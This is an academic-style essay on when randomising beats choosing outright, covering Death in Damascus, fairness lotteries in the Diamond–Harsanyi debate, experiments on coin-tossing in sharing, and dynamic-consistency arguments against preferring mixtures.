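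Some opponents can learn a player's schedule, even though few can read it directly. Zollman's example is the poker player Annie Duke, whose opponent Erik Seidel knew her play well. Whenever she changed her approach, he adapted faster than she did. She beat him after adopting a randomised strategy that minimised her greatest expected loss. Such a strategy doesn't help against someone who can read the result of the randomising from the player's face.

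Icard sets such cases aside. He considers the value of randomising trivial in rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your probabilities before moving, because your choice determines what the opponent does. It is trivial in the sense that the proof does not apply to such a game. But people who design patrols or audits have to decide whether their opponents can observe them, and the answer determines whether randomising is worthwhile.

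### Death in Damascus

An opponent who predicts a choice can have the same effect as one who observes it. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a woman must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. His predictions are never wrong. Survival has a utility of 10 and dying has a utility of 0.

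Each city seems to mean certain death, and so does any mixture of the two. However, suppose Death can predict that she will toss a coin, but not how it will land. Tossing then gives her an even chance of survival, worth 5. As in the guard's case, a biased coin would be worse if Death knew the bias, since he could wait in the city she was more likely to choose.

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed added a small fee for using the coin and used the case to argue against *causal decision theory*, in which an act is worth what it can be expected to bring about. In its main rival, *evidential decision theory*, an act is worth what the agent should expect on learning that she has done it. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the contrast as one between good effects and good news, and Ahmed as a defender of the evidential side.

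Under both theories, people should maximise expected utility, but the theories assign different lotteries to the same act. For the evidential theorist, going to Aleppo is a sure sign that Death is in Aleppo, so going there is worth 0. The coin is worth 4 after a fee of 1, so she should buy it.

For the causal theorist, Death is already in one of the cities, and nothing she does now can move him. If she thinks he is in Aleppo with probability q, then going to Aleppo is worth 10(1-q) and going to Damascus is worth 10q. Tossing a free coin is worth the average of the two, which is always 5. The fixed-outcomes condition therefore holds on her way of evaluating acts, and tossing a free coin can't be worth more than going to either city. With the fee, tossing the coin is worth 4, while going to at least one of the cities is worth 5 or more.

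Ahmed thinks it absurd to turn down an even chance of survival to save a small fee, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* also treats the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. A blog post with the same title as his article, *Dicing with death*, replies that his argument ignores what happens while the woman deliberates. As she leans towards Aleppo, she should become more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better, and vice versa. She ends up perfectly undecided. Something other than reasoning then has to settle where she goes, and to her, this works like a free coin toss.

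Whether she should buy the real coin depends on which of these two chance processes Death can foresee. With a fee of 1, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided | Buying the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 4 |
| Only how the coin lands | 5 | -1 |
| Only how her indecision ends | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | -1 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row, where the post concedes that causal decision theory gives no stable advice. If the woman is sure that she will buy the coin, Death's location no longer depends on her decision, and she would do better to go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. But if she decides to do that, Death will be there. The post suggests that the theory may give no advice in this case, or that it may need a further rule for ranking unstable choices, under which buying the coin would rank highest. It also questions how obvious the case for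 buying the coin is by raising the price from a small fee to the loss of both arms.

On the evidential view, the coin is worth having only because Death can't foresee how it will land. If he can, he waits in the city it will send her to, and she dies just as she would if she chose a city herself. If he foresees the toss with probability f and otherwise guesses, her chance of survival is (1-f)/2, so the coin loses value in proportion to f.

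The coin helps the woman only if Death makes his prediction before the toss or can't follow her thoughts after it. As Zollman points out, if she sees the coin land and Death can then predict that she will obey it, she faces the same problem as before and will want another coin.

A predictor could also penalise randomising. If Death sends an assistant to the second city whenever he expects a toss, the coin is worth nothing. If he only makes people who toss coins suffer on the way, lowering their utility by c units, a free coin is worth 5-c, and the evidential theorist should toss it only if c is less than 5. Death's ignorance of the outcome makes the toss better than a mixture of two certain deaths, and the penalty reduces that advantage.

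### When the toss itself changes the result

Randomising can help even when nobody predicts your choice, if the act of tossing a coin has effects of its own. In an example of Zollman's, a judgmental host offers you two cookies, one much larger than the other. He will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one. But if he sees you toss a coin to decide, he will think well of you whichever you get.

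Suppose the large cookie is worth 2, the small one 1, and the host's bad opinion -3. Choosing the large cookie is worth -1 and choosing the small one -2, while the toss is worth 1½. The toss is not a mixture of the other two options, because it leads to a cookie with the host's approval, which neither of them does. The traveller who tossed a coin to spare herself regret gained in the same way, but by avoiding her own bad opinion instead of a host's.

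The example has some experimental support. Zollman cites a 2013 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which people were more forgiving of an unfair division if it came from a coin toss, even when the person who benefited could have chosen a fair division instead of tossing the coin.

The guest wants the host to see a toss, but he has no use for its randomness. If he could secretly ignore the coin and take the large cookie, he would get 2 instead of 1½. Zollman makes the same criticism of the coin in Death in Damascus. The woman tosses it because she has no other way to keep Death from knowing where she will be, and her own uncertainty is a side effect. She would be just as happy to decide on Aleppo if she could do so in a way that Death couldn't predict. The guard can toss her coin a week early, read the result and plan her evenings around it, as long as the attacker doesn't find out.

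## Can fairness make a coin toss better than either outcome?

The guest in front of his host, the guard and the woman in Damascus all use a coin because of its effect on somebody else, not because they value chance for its own sake. But someone who has to give an indivisible thing to one of several people may well value chance for its own sake, because a toss seems fairer than choosing the recipient.

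### One good and two equal claims

In 1955 John Harsanyi used the axioms of expected utility to argue for a form of utilitarianism. Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that Harsanyi assumed that every individual's preferences satisfy the axioms, that society's ranking satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

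The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. Let A be the outcome in which the first person gets the good and B the outcome in which the second does. Since the claims are equal, A ~ B, and independence then makes a fair toss exactly as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was strictly better, because it gives the second person a "fair shake". In symbols,

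½A + ½B ≻ A and ½A + ½B ≻ B.

This is a preference for randomisation in the exact sense, so the replacement argument turns it into a contradiction.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of a donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. The conflict is easy to see if we list what happens on each side of the coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
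|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | First patient gets the kidney | Second patient gets the kidney |
| Give it to the first patient | First patient gets the kidney | First patient gets the kidney |

The two policies have the same result on heads and equally good results on tails, so the policies seem equally good. Anyone who prefers the toss has to reject this inference or deny that the table describes the results fully.

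Only the planner ranks the coin toss first, since each patient would rather have the kidney for certain. Diamond's objection therefore applies to expected utility only as a theory of what is best for individuals together, not as a theory of what each one wants.

Machina's 1989 version removes this distinction because the preference for randomisation belongs to one person. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers to toss a coin. If either child's getting the treat has a utility of 1 for her, the formula gives the toss a utility of 1 as well, and no other choice of numbers would rank the toss above both outcomes.

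A mother might prefer to toss a coin even if she isn't exactly indifferent between the outcomes. Suppose Abigail would enjoy the treat a little more, so that giving it to her is worth 1.05 and giving it to the other child is worth 1. The toss is then worth 1.025, so an expected-utility maximiser would give the treat to Abigail. A mother who still wanted to toss would be giving up a slightly better result for a fairer way of choosing.

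### Does the toss have any value of its own?

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not promote fairness. One reason to agree with him is that one person gets the good and the other gets nothing, with or without the coin. If he is right, people who share Diamond's intuition must be responding to something else that usually comes with a lottery.

Fairness may make a lottery better than any of its outcomes in some cases. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and also guard against "partiality and oppression". Protection against partiality is a real benefit, but it doesn't contradict expected-utility theory's result, because it makes a lottery better than leaving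 the choice to a sailor who may favour his friends without necessarily making it better than every outcome the lottery could have.

Machina's example is harder to explain this way. The mother loves both children equally and has no reason to distrust herself. If she still prefers the toss, a follower of Harsanyi has to say that she is applying a good rule where the reasons for it are missing. That is possible, but to accept it she would have to give up a conviction that many people would keep on reflection.

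Harsanyi also argued that even if chance did matter, what he called the "great biological lottery" has already provided it. Suppose a country must send one of two people to war, and they are alike except that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that sends the green-eyed person already gives them equal chances, though it looks arbitrary, because before they were born each was equally likely to have green eyes.

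Epstein and Segal answer that society should toss a coin only if it now ranks the two results equally. If society accepts that birth has settled who goes, the results are no longer tied, and a toss would make things worse. If it doesn't accept this, the results are still tied and society should toss. This position is consistent, but it doesn't determine which past luck counts. A defender of Diamond still has to explain why a coin settles the matter fairly and eye colour doesn't.

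The argument from nature also creates a difficulty for Harsanyi's side. If surgeons could swap organs between people without cost or risk, the state could respond to each kidney failure by picking a healthy person at random and forcing the two to exchange kidneys. One person has a bad kidney either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent between this policy and leaving the kidneys where they are. Epstein and Segal's society strictly prefers to leave them, because illness has already distributed the burden by chance and a second lottery would overturn the result. Their mother would refuse to toss the coin again for the same reason.

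### A social ranking that favours the toss

Instead of explaining Diamond's preference away, Epstein and Segal build it into society's ranking. They keep expected utility for individuals and require society to prefer a lottery if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. They keep continuity for society but drop independence and put two other conditions in its place:

- If society ranks two lotteries equal, it doesn't matter which of them has the larger share in a mixture. A 70–30 lottery for the kidney is as good as a 30–70 one. This is weaker than independence, which would make both lotteries exactly as good as giving the kidney to either patient.
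- If society ranks two lotteries equal but some individuals prefer one and some the other, a fair toss between them is strictly better than either. This contradicts independence.

The second condition doesn't apply when everybody is indifferent, since nobody then has a claim that a toss could treat fairly.

They prove that a social ranking satisfies all these conditions if and only if some quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities represents it. The function must increase with each person's utility, and it must be strictly quasi-concave, which here means that averaging two different but equally good distributions of utility gives a better one. For two people with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, one such function is

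W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 it becomes (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks everything as the utilitarian sum does. Lower values of λ give more weight to equality. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it and going without is worth 0, the results are:

| First patient's chance | W with λ = 0 | W with λ = ½ | W with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
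| 70% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

(Only numbers in the same column can be compared.)

The preference for the toss depends on when we apply W. A fair toss gives both patients an expected utility of ½, and W is higher because they are equal. Once the coin has landed, their utilities are 1 and 0, just as if there had been no toss. If we calculated W for heads and for tails and averaged the two, the toss would be worth λ, the same as giving the kidney to the first patient. So to prefer the toss, society must dislike inequality in people's *prospects*, not only in their final utilities.

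Maximizing W rarely requires a lottery when people can share the good itself. Epstein and Segal point out that in an ordinary economy with divisible goods and risk-averse people, society can reach the same combinations of utilities with or without lotteries. Giving two people half a cake each is at least as good as tossing a coin for the whole cake. The theorem shows that someone with a preference for tossing a coin can still have a precise and orderly ranking. It doesn't settle the dispute with Harsanyi, because it assumes that preference, which he rejects.

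### Redescribing the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome offers the mother a way to keep both her preference and the axioms. The outcomes listed so far specify only who gets the treat, not how. If she cares about fairness, "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and "Abigail simply gets it" are different outcomes, just as getting money honestly differs from getting it dishonestly. Suppose giving the treat to either child is worth 1 without a toss and 1.2 after a fair one. The toss is then worth ½(1.2) + ½(1.2) = 1.2, which is more than 1, so she should toss.

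Preferring the toss doesn't violate independence. The toss is a mixture of two outcomes worth 1.2 each, and it is no better than either of them. It is better than simply choosing a child, but that isn't one of its components. The same defence applies to the traveller who tossed a coin to spare herself regret.

We can keep Harsanyi's utilitarianism this way too. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, we can count the harm of unfair treatment as part of each person's wellbeing. If Benjamin's utility is 0 when he loses a fair toss and -0.2 when his mother passes him over, the toss gives a higher sum of the children's utilities.

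The obvious objection to this defence is that, if any difference between outcomes may count, we can make any preference consistent with the axioms. A traveller who prefers a toss to both Paris and London can say that Paris-after-a-toss is a different outcome from Paris. A traveller who prefers Paris to London, London to Rome and Rome to Paris can say that Rome-instead-of-Paris is different from Rome-instead-of-London, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. The theorem that no expected-utility maximiser prefers a mixture to both its components would still be true, but neither it nor the axioms would rule out any preference.

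Broome argues that we may split an outcome in two only if the difference justifies a preference between them. Fairness is a good reason to care how Abigail came by the treat, so the mother may distinguish the two cases. A traveller who feels no regret or suspense, and simply insists that Paris is better after a toss, has given no such reason. She must therefore treat the two weeks in Paris as one outcome, and her preference for the toss violates independence.

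Broome's restriction gives the axioms content again, but it means that nobody can tell whether a set of preferences is consistent without first deciding what is worth caring about. Expected-utility theory is usually presented as a theory of consistency, which takes people's preferences as given and tests only whether they fit together. Economists who think that tastes are beyond criticism can't use the restriction.

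The restriction also doesn't settle who is right about the mother. Diamond thinks a fair toss justifies a preference, so he may treat the outcomes as different. Harsanyi thinks it doesn't, so he must treat them as the same and conclude that she is irrational. Their dispute is then about whether fair chances matter rather than about independence, as it probably should be.

Bradley and Stefánsson also doubt that we can always redescribe outcomes in the required way without contradiction. Trouble can arise because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes. If "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives it with probability one. But nobody can offer the mother that lottery before the toss, because a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. She would have to rank impossible options for the theorem to apply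 to her.

### Chances as goods

Bradley and Stefánsson's own solution, *chance-sensitive utility*, lets people care about chances directly. In this theory, which they first proposed in 2015, preferences cover statements about both chances and results. The value of a result may depend on the lottery it came from, so the chance of getting a good can be valuable in itself.

Suppose getting the kidney is worth 1 to a patient, not getting it after an even chance is worth 0.2, and not getting it without any chance is worth 0. An even chance of the kidney is worth ½(1) + ½(0.2) = 0.6. If both patients value chances this way, a toss produces a total of 1.2, while giving the kidney to one of them outright produces 1, so even a planner who cares only about the total should toss. The proof from the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes that a result has the same utility in a mixture as in the mixture's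 components.

In this example, raising someone's chance from 0 to 50% is worth 0.6, while raising it from 50% to 100% is worth only 0.4. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this to the diminishing value of ordinary resources. If extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, a utilitarian has a reason to spread money evenly, and for the same reason should spread chances evenly. A planner who also cares about equality has a further reason to do so, since a fair toss gives everyone the same chance.

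But the conclusion can reverse if the patients dislike risk. Suppose each patient values a chance p of the kidney at p², so that an even chance is worth only ¼. The toss then has a total value of ½, while giving the kidney to one patient outright has a total value of 1, so a planner who adds up the patients' values should not toss the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson derive a general condition for a lottery to be better than either of its outcomes, which can be illustrated with money. Suppose a planner can give $100 to one of two people or hold a fair lottery for it, and the lottery is as good for each of them as a certain $c. If the planner respects what is good for each person, she ranks the lottery equal to giving each of them $c. Suppose she also ranks giving $100 to one and nothing to the other equal to giving each of them $e. The lottery is then better than either outcome exactly when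 c is greater than e, as when c = 50 and e = 40. Diamond's judgement therefore holds only if the planner dislikes inequality more than the two people dislike risk.

A chance is less clearly good for someone who loses. A patient who dies without a kidney is no healthier for having had an even chance of one. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that the chance was still good for her, whether or not she wanted it. They also argue that people seem to value chances as their theory requires, because this would explain a common dislike of unknown probabilities. This is some evidence about what people want, but it doesn't show that a chance benefits someone who loses.

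They concede that without further restrictions the theory may be too permissive, since it allows almost any attitude to chances. This raises the worry about emptiness again in a new form. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a fair lottery is best. If the value of chances diminishes faster for one patient than for the other, a biased lottery can produce more total good.

### Experiments on sharing

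Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, tested whether people toss coins when somebody else's money is at stake. In their main experiment, in Munich, each decider could take €7.50 and leave a stranger with nothing, take €5 and give the stranger €5, or let a computer choose between the two with equal chances. In a comparison with no stranger, the options were either €7.50 or €5 plus a coffee mug with some tea bags.

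| Choice | Kept the larger sum | Took the alternative | Let chance decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a stranger | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Share, with a fee for randomising | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Keep €1 or give it to the Red Cross | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Buy a mug | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The samples were small. The 28% in the first row is 13 of 46 people, and the 6% in the last row is 3 of 48. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. In two other versions of the mug experiment, 8% and 11% of people randomised.

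The fee matters because indifferent people can toss a coin without violating expected-utility theory. It took €0.10 from both the decider and the stranger, so an indifferent decider should have avoided it, yet a fifth of deciders paid. In the Red Cross version, the charity never learned that there had been a choice, so people probably did not randomise only to look good to the recipient. They may still have wanted to look good to the experimenter or to themselves.

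Sandroni and colleagues also asked the deciders in the main experiment about Allais's two choices. About 35% gave answers that violate expected utility, but only one of them also randomised. The people who toss coins over sharing don't seem to be the ones who violate independence when only their own money is at stake.

However, this isn't quite Diamond's case, because the deciders could choose an equal division of €5 each, and a toss between that and keeping everything is no fairer than the equal division. On average the toss gave the decider €6.25 and the stranger €2.50. It looks more like a compromise between generosity and self-interest than a fair way to settle equal claims. Sandroni and colleagues acknowledge that people might have chosen an intermediate split if one had been available.

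They came closer to Machina's example by asking 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy. About 95% chose to toss a coin, but they could have been indifferent about which child got the candy. When another 101 people were told that the candy was green and that only one child liked green best, 67% still chose the toss, and the rest gave the candy to that child. This is the more direct evidence for Machina's preference, although the choices were hypothetical.

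In an experiment by Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong, a decider could choose any mixture of two ways to divide money with another person. About half the participants chose to randomize, according to *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022). The paper also describes a field experiment in which potential donors gave 20% more if they could let a coin toss determine which charity received the money.

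But people can choose a mixture without wanting equal chances. In *Social decisions under risk. Evidence from the probabilistic dictator game*, many subjects gave the other player some chance of winning a prize, even when only one of them could win. They hardly ever made the two players' expected winnings equal, and they gave away more when the other player's prize was relatively large. *Excusable Selfishness* describes the preference for equal chances as "quite weak" and cites several experiments, including Miao and Zhong's, in which most subjects maximised their own chance of winning.

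People's views of fairness can also change once they know the result. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) let subjects choose both before and after the uncertainty was resolved. Most commonly, subjects chose the ex ante fair option beforehand, then switched to the ex post fair option afterward.

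## What goes wrong for an agent who prefers the mixture?

Many participants in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment chose one option before the uncertainty was resolved and another afterward. Anyone who strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results is open to the same reversal, whether or not she cares about fairness, because once the coin lands she is left with a result she likes less than the toss. A dealer who knows her preferences can profit from this.

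### Paying for another toss

Suppose the traveller gives a week in Paris and a week in London a score of 10 each, and a fair coin toss between them a score of 12. The scores show only how she ranks the options and can't be expected utilities. Suppose also that a fee of 1 lowers the score of any option by 1.

Suppose an agent scores a ticket to Paris or a ticket to London at 10, but a coin toss between them at 12. She starts with the toss. Once the coin lands and she holds one of the tickets, a dealer offers to take it back and toss again for a fee of 1. Whichever ticket she holds, she accepts, because a new toss less the fee scores 11. She now has an even chance of Paris or London, as she did at the start, but is 1 poorer.

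When the second coin lands, she holds a ticket again, and the dealer can repeat the offer. If she considers only the current choice, she pays every time. After ten offers she has paid 10, and she still gets one week in one city. The dealer could charge anything below 2 for each toss.

An expected-utility maximiser is safe because she values a toss at the average of the two tickets, so its value can't drop both when the coin lands heads and when it lands tails.

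The traveller's position is worse if she has a favourite, as Dekel and colleagues point out. Suppose she values Paris at 10, London at 9 and the coin toss between them at 12. If the coin picks London and she can still take the Paris ticket, she will. Unless somebody holds her to the result, she will always go to Paris, so she can't carry out the toss she valued at 12.

### What foresight can save

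Thinking ahead does not help the traveller if the dealer makes a single offer, after the coin has landed. She can predict that she will accept it, but she has nothing to decide before the coin lands, and afterwards she compares 10 with 11 as before.

Foresight does help with a series of offers if she knows how many there will be. If there will be five, she will accept the fifth, because nothing comes after it. At the fourth, she can refuse and pay one fee later, which leaves her with a toss worth 11, or accept and pay two fees, which leaves her with a toss worth 10, so she refuses. The same comparison makes her refuse the first three, so she pays 1 instead of 5. Decision theorists call this reasoning from the last choice to the first *backward induction*, and they call an agent who uses it *sophisticated*.

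She would also pay to commit herself to the first toss's result. With one offer still to come, she expects to end up with a toss less a fee of 1. If a lawyer will hold her to the first result for 0.5, she hires the lawyer, because that leaves her with 11.5. She could have had the same toss for free by refusing the dealer's offer herself. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) considers this kind of loss the most serious charge against people who violate independence, because however the coin lands, the agent gets a worse result than she could have had.

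Teddy Seidenfeld answers that the free option was never open to the traveller. She knows that she will accept the dealer's offer, so she can't choose to "toss, then refuse". Thoma finds this unsatisfying, because the option is closed off only by the traveller's habit of always choosing what she ranks highest at the time, and anyone who uses that habit to excuse her must first defend it.

### Green's theorem

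Defenders of expected utility used to say that anyone who violated independence could be led to "make book against himself", accepting one trade after another until he was sure to lose. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, remarks that people quoted this argument widely though apparently nobody had ever written it down. He also thought it was wrong as it stood. His own version depends on the following assumptions:

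- The outcomes are sums of money within some fixed range. The agent's ranking of lotteries over them is complete, transitive and continuous, and she always prefers to shift probability towards larger sums.
- She accepts reduction, and she uses the same ranking at every stage, whatever has happened before.
- An outsider knows her ranking. He can let her lottery play out in stages that she observes, and between stages he can offer to exchange whatever she still holds. She accepts if she ranks the new lottery at least as high as the old one.

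Suppose an agent starts with a sure sum of money. Green proves that if her preferences are quasi-convex, no series of trades she would accept can leave her with a lottery that the sum *stochastically dominates*, which here means one that never pays more than the sum and may pay less. If her preferences are not quasi-convex, there is some starting sum from which an outsider can lead her to such a lottery through trades she would accept.

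Suppose she values two gambles, A and B, at £10 each, and values a fair coin toss between them at £12. (A and B must be gambles, because nobody who always prefers more money would rank a toss between two sure sums above the larger one.) She starts with £12 and trades it to the outsider for the toss. The coin lands, and she holds A or B, which she trades back to him for £10. He now has both gambles and £2 of her money, and he has taken no risk. She ranked the two sides of each trade equal, so a few pence in her favour each time would make her want to trade.

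If the agent's preferences are quasi-convex, the scheme fails at the stage where the coin lands. She never ranks a mixture above all of its components, so at least one branch of any lottery is as good to her as the whole. Under Green's other assumptions, if one branch is worse than the whole, another must be better. Since she never accepts a trade for the worse, following the best branch at each stage leads to a lottery at least as good as the money she started with. Such a lottery can't pay less than the original sum in every case. The outsider may leave her poorer on some branches, but only if she has a chance of being richer on another.

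This is why the theorem proves no more than quasi-convexity. The Allais chooser with weighted utility violates independence, but she never ranks a mixture above both of its components, so nobody can exploit her in this way if she starts with a sure sum. She is vulnerable only if she starts with a risk. Suppose she owns an 11% chance of 1 million. For a small fee, the outsider promises that if she wins, he will replace the million with a gamble that has a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. She accepts because she prefers the resulting 10% chance of 5 million to her original 11% chance of 1 million. But if she wins, she prefers a sure million to the gamble, so she trades back. Overall, she is left with the same 11% chance of 1 million, less the fee.

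Green proves that every violation of independence leaves the agent open to something like this from some risky starting point, if the outsider can observe how her initial risk turns out. An expected-utility maximiser is safe from every starting point. But whether anyone holds the risks that would expose her is a question of fact, so Green describes his results as a strong argument for quasi-convexity, which is the result about mixtures, and only a qualified argument for independence.

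### Stronger assumptions and stronger conclusions

Economists have derived stronger conditions than quasi-convexity by requiring more than that dealers cannot exploit the agent. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, study *decision trees*, in which choices alternate with chance events. They assume that the agent has a continuous ranking of lotteries, prefers better chances of more money, and always follows the plan whose lottery she ranks highest at the outset. These assumptions alone put no further restriction on her ranking. They then add a condition that would let her work out each part of a plan separately, as in dynamic programming.

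Their example is a commuter with two equally good plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If she can solve the problem in parts, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good. This fails for the traveller, who will choose a city after a coin has landed. "Paris on heads, London on tails" and "London on heads, Paris on tails" are both among her best plans, but combining the heads half of the first with the tails half of the second gives Paris either way, which she scores at 10 instead of 12.

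People who dislike mixtures also violate the condition. For the traveller who had to pack before the toss, the best plans are Paris either way and London either way. Combining them lets the toss decide where she goes, which she ranks lower. So the condition rules out ranking a mixture above both its components or below both, and Gul and Lantto prove that it is equivalent to betweenness.

They show that another condition, *weak consequentialism*, is also equivalent. It applies when, partway through a plan, the agent can still choose an option that was best at the start and has gained no new options. Choosing that option must then be part of some best plan. She can't be disappointed, because the best option is still there, and she can't be elated, because she has no new ones. Suppose the traveller can choose between Paris, London and a fresh toss after the coin lands. If she likes a fair toss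 best, she can still choose one on heads by tossing again. But tossing again on heads and going to London on tails gives her only a ¼ chance of Paris, instead of the ½ chance she wanted.

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) got all of expected utility by using a stronger condition, which he called *consequentialism* (unrelated to the moral theory of the same name). It requires that what the agent chooses at any point depend only on what can still happen from there, whatever decision tree that point belongs to. Suppose she picks Paris over London when that is her only decision. Then she must also pick Paris when a die roll decides whether she gets that choice (even) or something else, C (odd). If she also follows the plan she ranks highest at the outset, she must rank ½ Paris + ½C above ½ London + ½C. This is the independence axiom, and with continuity it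 gives expected utility.

| | What the agent's conduct over time must satisfy | What follows for her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No acceptable trades turn a sure sum into a lottery it dominates | Quasi-convexity |
| Gul and Lantto | She follows her best plan, and can combine equally good plans part by part | Betweenness |
| Hammond | She follows her best plan, and each choice depends only on what can still happen | Independence |

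Someone who prefers mixtures fails all three tests, so she can't defend her preference by rejecting only the last. In a footnote, Gul and Lantto set aside one possible exception, Machina's mother, because her preference comes from fairness and may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

### An argument without a dealer

Nobody makes a profit in Gustafsson's version of the argument, so it shows more than that one should stay away from dealers. He needs only two premises for the weakest form of independence. First, at every point she might reach, a rational agent never follows a plan when she ranks the prospects of another available plan higher. Second, rational preferences can't, in any possible situation, force anyone to break a requirement of rationality.

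Suppose a coin will send the traveller to London if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she can choose between a ticket to Paris and a fresh fair toss between the two cities. She scores a fair toss at 12, either city at 10, and a lottery with a ¼ chance of Paris and a ¾ chance of London at 11. There are two plans:

| What she does on heads | Score before the coin lands | Score once it lands heads |
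|---|---|---|
| Takes the ticket to Paris | 12 | 10 |
| Tosses again | 11 | 12 |

If she plans to toss again, she is following the worse plan at the start. If she plans to take the ticket, she is following the worse plan once the coin lands heads. Either way, she can't satisfy the first premise, so by the second premise her preferences are irrational.

This doesn't yet work against a traveller who wants only some uncertainty and scores every toss at 12, whatever its odds. Before the coin lands, she ranks the two plans equally, so she can toss again on heads without going against her ranking. Gustafsson deals with such cases by making one option slightly worse. If the second toss carries a fee that lowers its score by 0.1, she still prefers it on heads, by 11.9 to 10. But before the coin lands, she prefers the plan of taking the ticket, because the other plan is the same kind of gamble with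 an added chance of paying the fee.

However, the extension assumes that a strict preference survives some small worsening of the better option, that making some results of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse, and that preferences are transitive. To cover people who can't compare some lotteries, he also has to assume completeness, and he doubts that an argument of this kind could show that rationality requires completeness.

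The premise about every possible situation is the easiest to resist. A traveller might say that her preferences serve her well in the situations she actually meets, and that a decision tree she will never face can't make her irrational. But this defence is weak in her case, because the tree requires only a coin and a chance to toss it again.

### Not wanting to know

Suppose a friend tosses the coin, books the trip and doesn't tell the traveller where she is going. While she doesn't know, she values the trip at 12. If the friend tells her, the value drops to 10, whether the destination is Paris or London. She knows this in advance, so if she goes by how she will rank her trip afterwards, she would give up as much as 2 points of value to keep the friend quiet.

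She may object that she cares about where she ends up, not about how she feels on the way. But if the dealer is waiting to sell her another toss for 1, she would still pay up to 1 not to hear the result of her first toss until the dealer has left, because she will buy another toss once she knows the result but not before.

Zollman raises this as a general objection to theories that recommend mixing. Under ordinary conditions, an expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information, because she can always ignore it. The traveller can't rely on herself to ignore it. She also wants to be ignorant of her own action, which is unusual.

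Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, reply that avoiding information can be sensible. Suppose that before the mother decides which child heads stands for, she learns that the coin has landed heads. She can no longer use that coin to treat the children fairly, so she had a good reason not to look. Following the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, they note that she avoids information only where it would interfere with something she is trying to do. If equal chances are worth having, counting this against her begs the question.

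This answers the complaint for the mother, whose reason for not looking ends once she has assigned the sides of the coin, but not for the traveller. She has already assigned them and still wants not to know the result after the toss, when the coin is of no further use to her.

### Machina's reply: the toss has been held

All these arguments assume that once the coin has landed, how it might have landed no longer matters. Machina (1989) rejects this assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says that for someone who violates independence, a risk she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant.

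The mother with one treat shows why this is plausible. Suppose she tosses the coin, Benjamin wins, and Abigail asks for another toss, pointing out that her mother preferred tossing to giving Benjamin the treat. The mother can answer that she wanted each child to have an even chance, and the first toss gave them that, so there is no need for another.

Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tosses again only if Benjamin wins the first toss, Abigail's overall chance of winning is ¾, with ½ from the first toss and ¼ from the second. Benjamin's chance is only ¼, so the second toss would undo the fairness of the first.

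The same reasoning protects the traveller from the dealer. After the coin lands, she judges her ticket to Paris as one half of a fair toss whose other half was London. Keeping the ticket completes a toss worth 12, while paying for another toss gives her at best the same toss less a fee. Since her later choices always agree with her original plan, she loses nothing to the dealer and has no reason to hire the lawyer. Dekel and colleagues note that, under Machina's assumptions, consistency over time does not restrict preferences.

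In Bradley and Stefánsson's harder case, a planner can give Robbie a good worth 1, or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it. Tossing slightly reduces what the winner gets, say to 0.95. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, no chances are left to spread, and Robbie would get more from the good than the winner would. A planner who looks only at the present choice will toss the coin, then give the good to Robbie anyway. A sophisticated planner will foresee this and give it to Robbie without tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson think she should toss and keep to the result, because the chance benefited both people, including the loser, and overriding the coin would take that benefit back.

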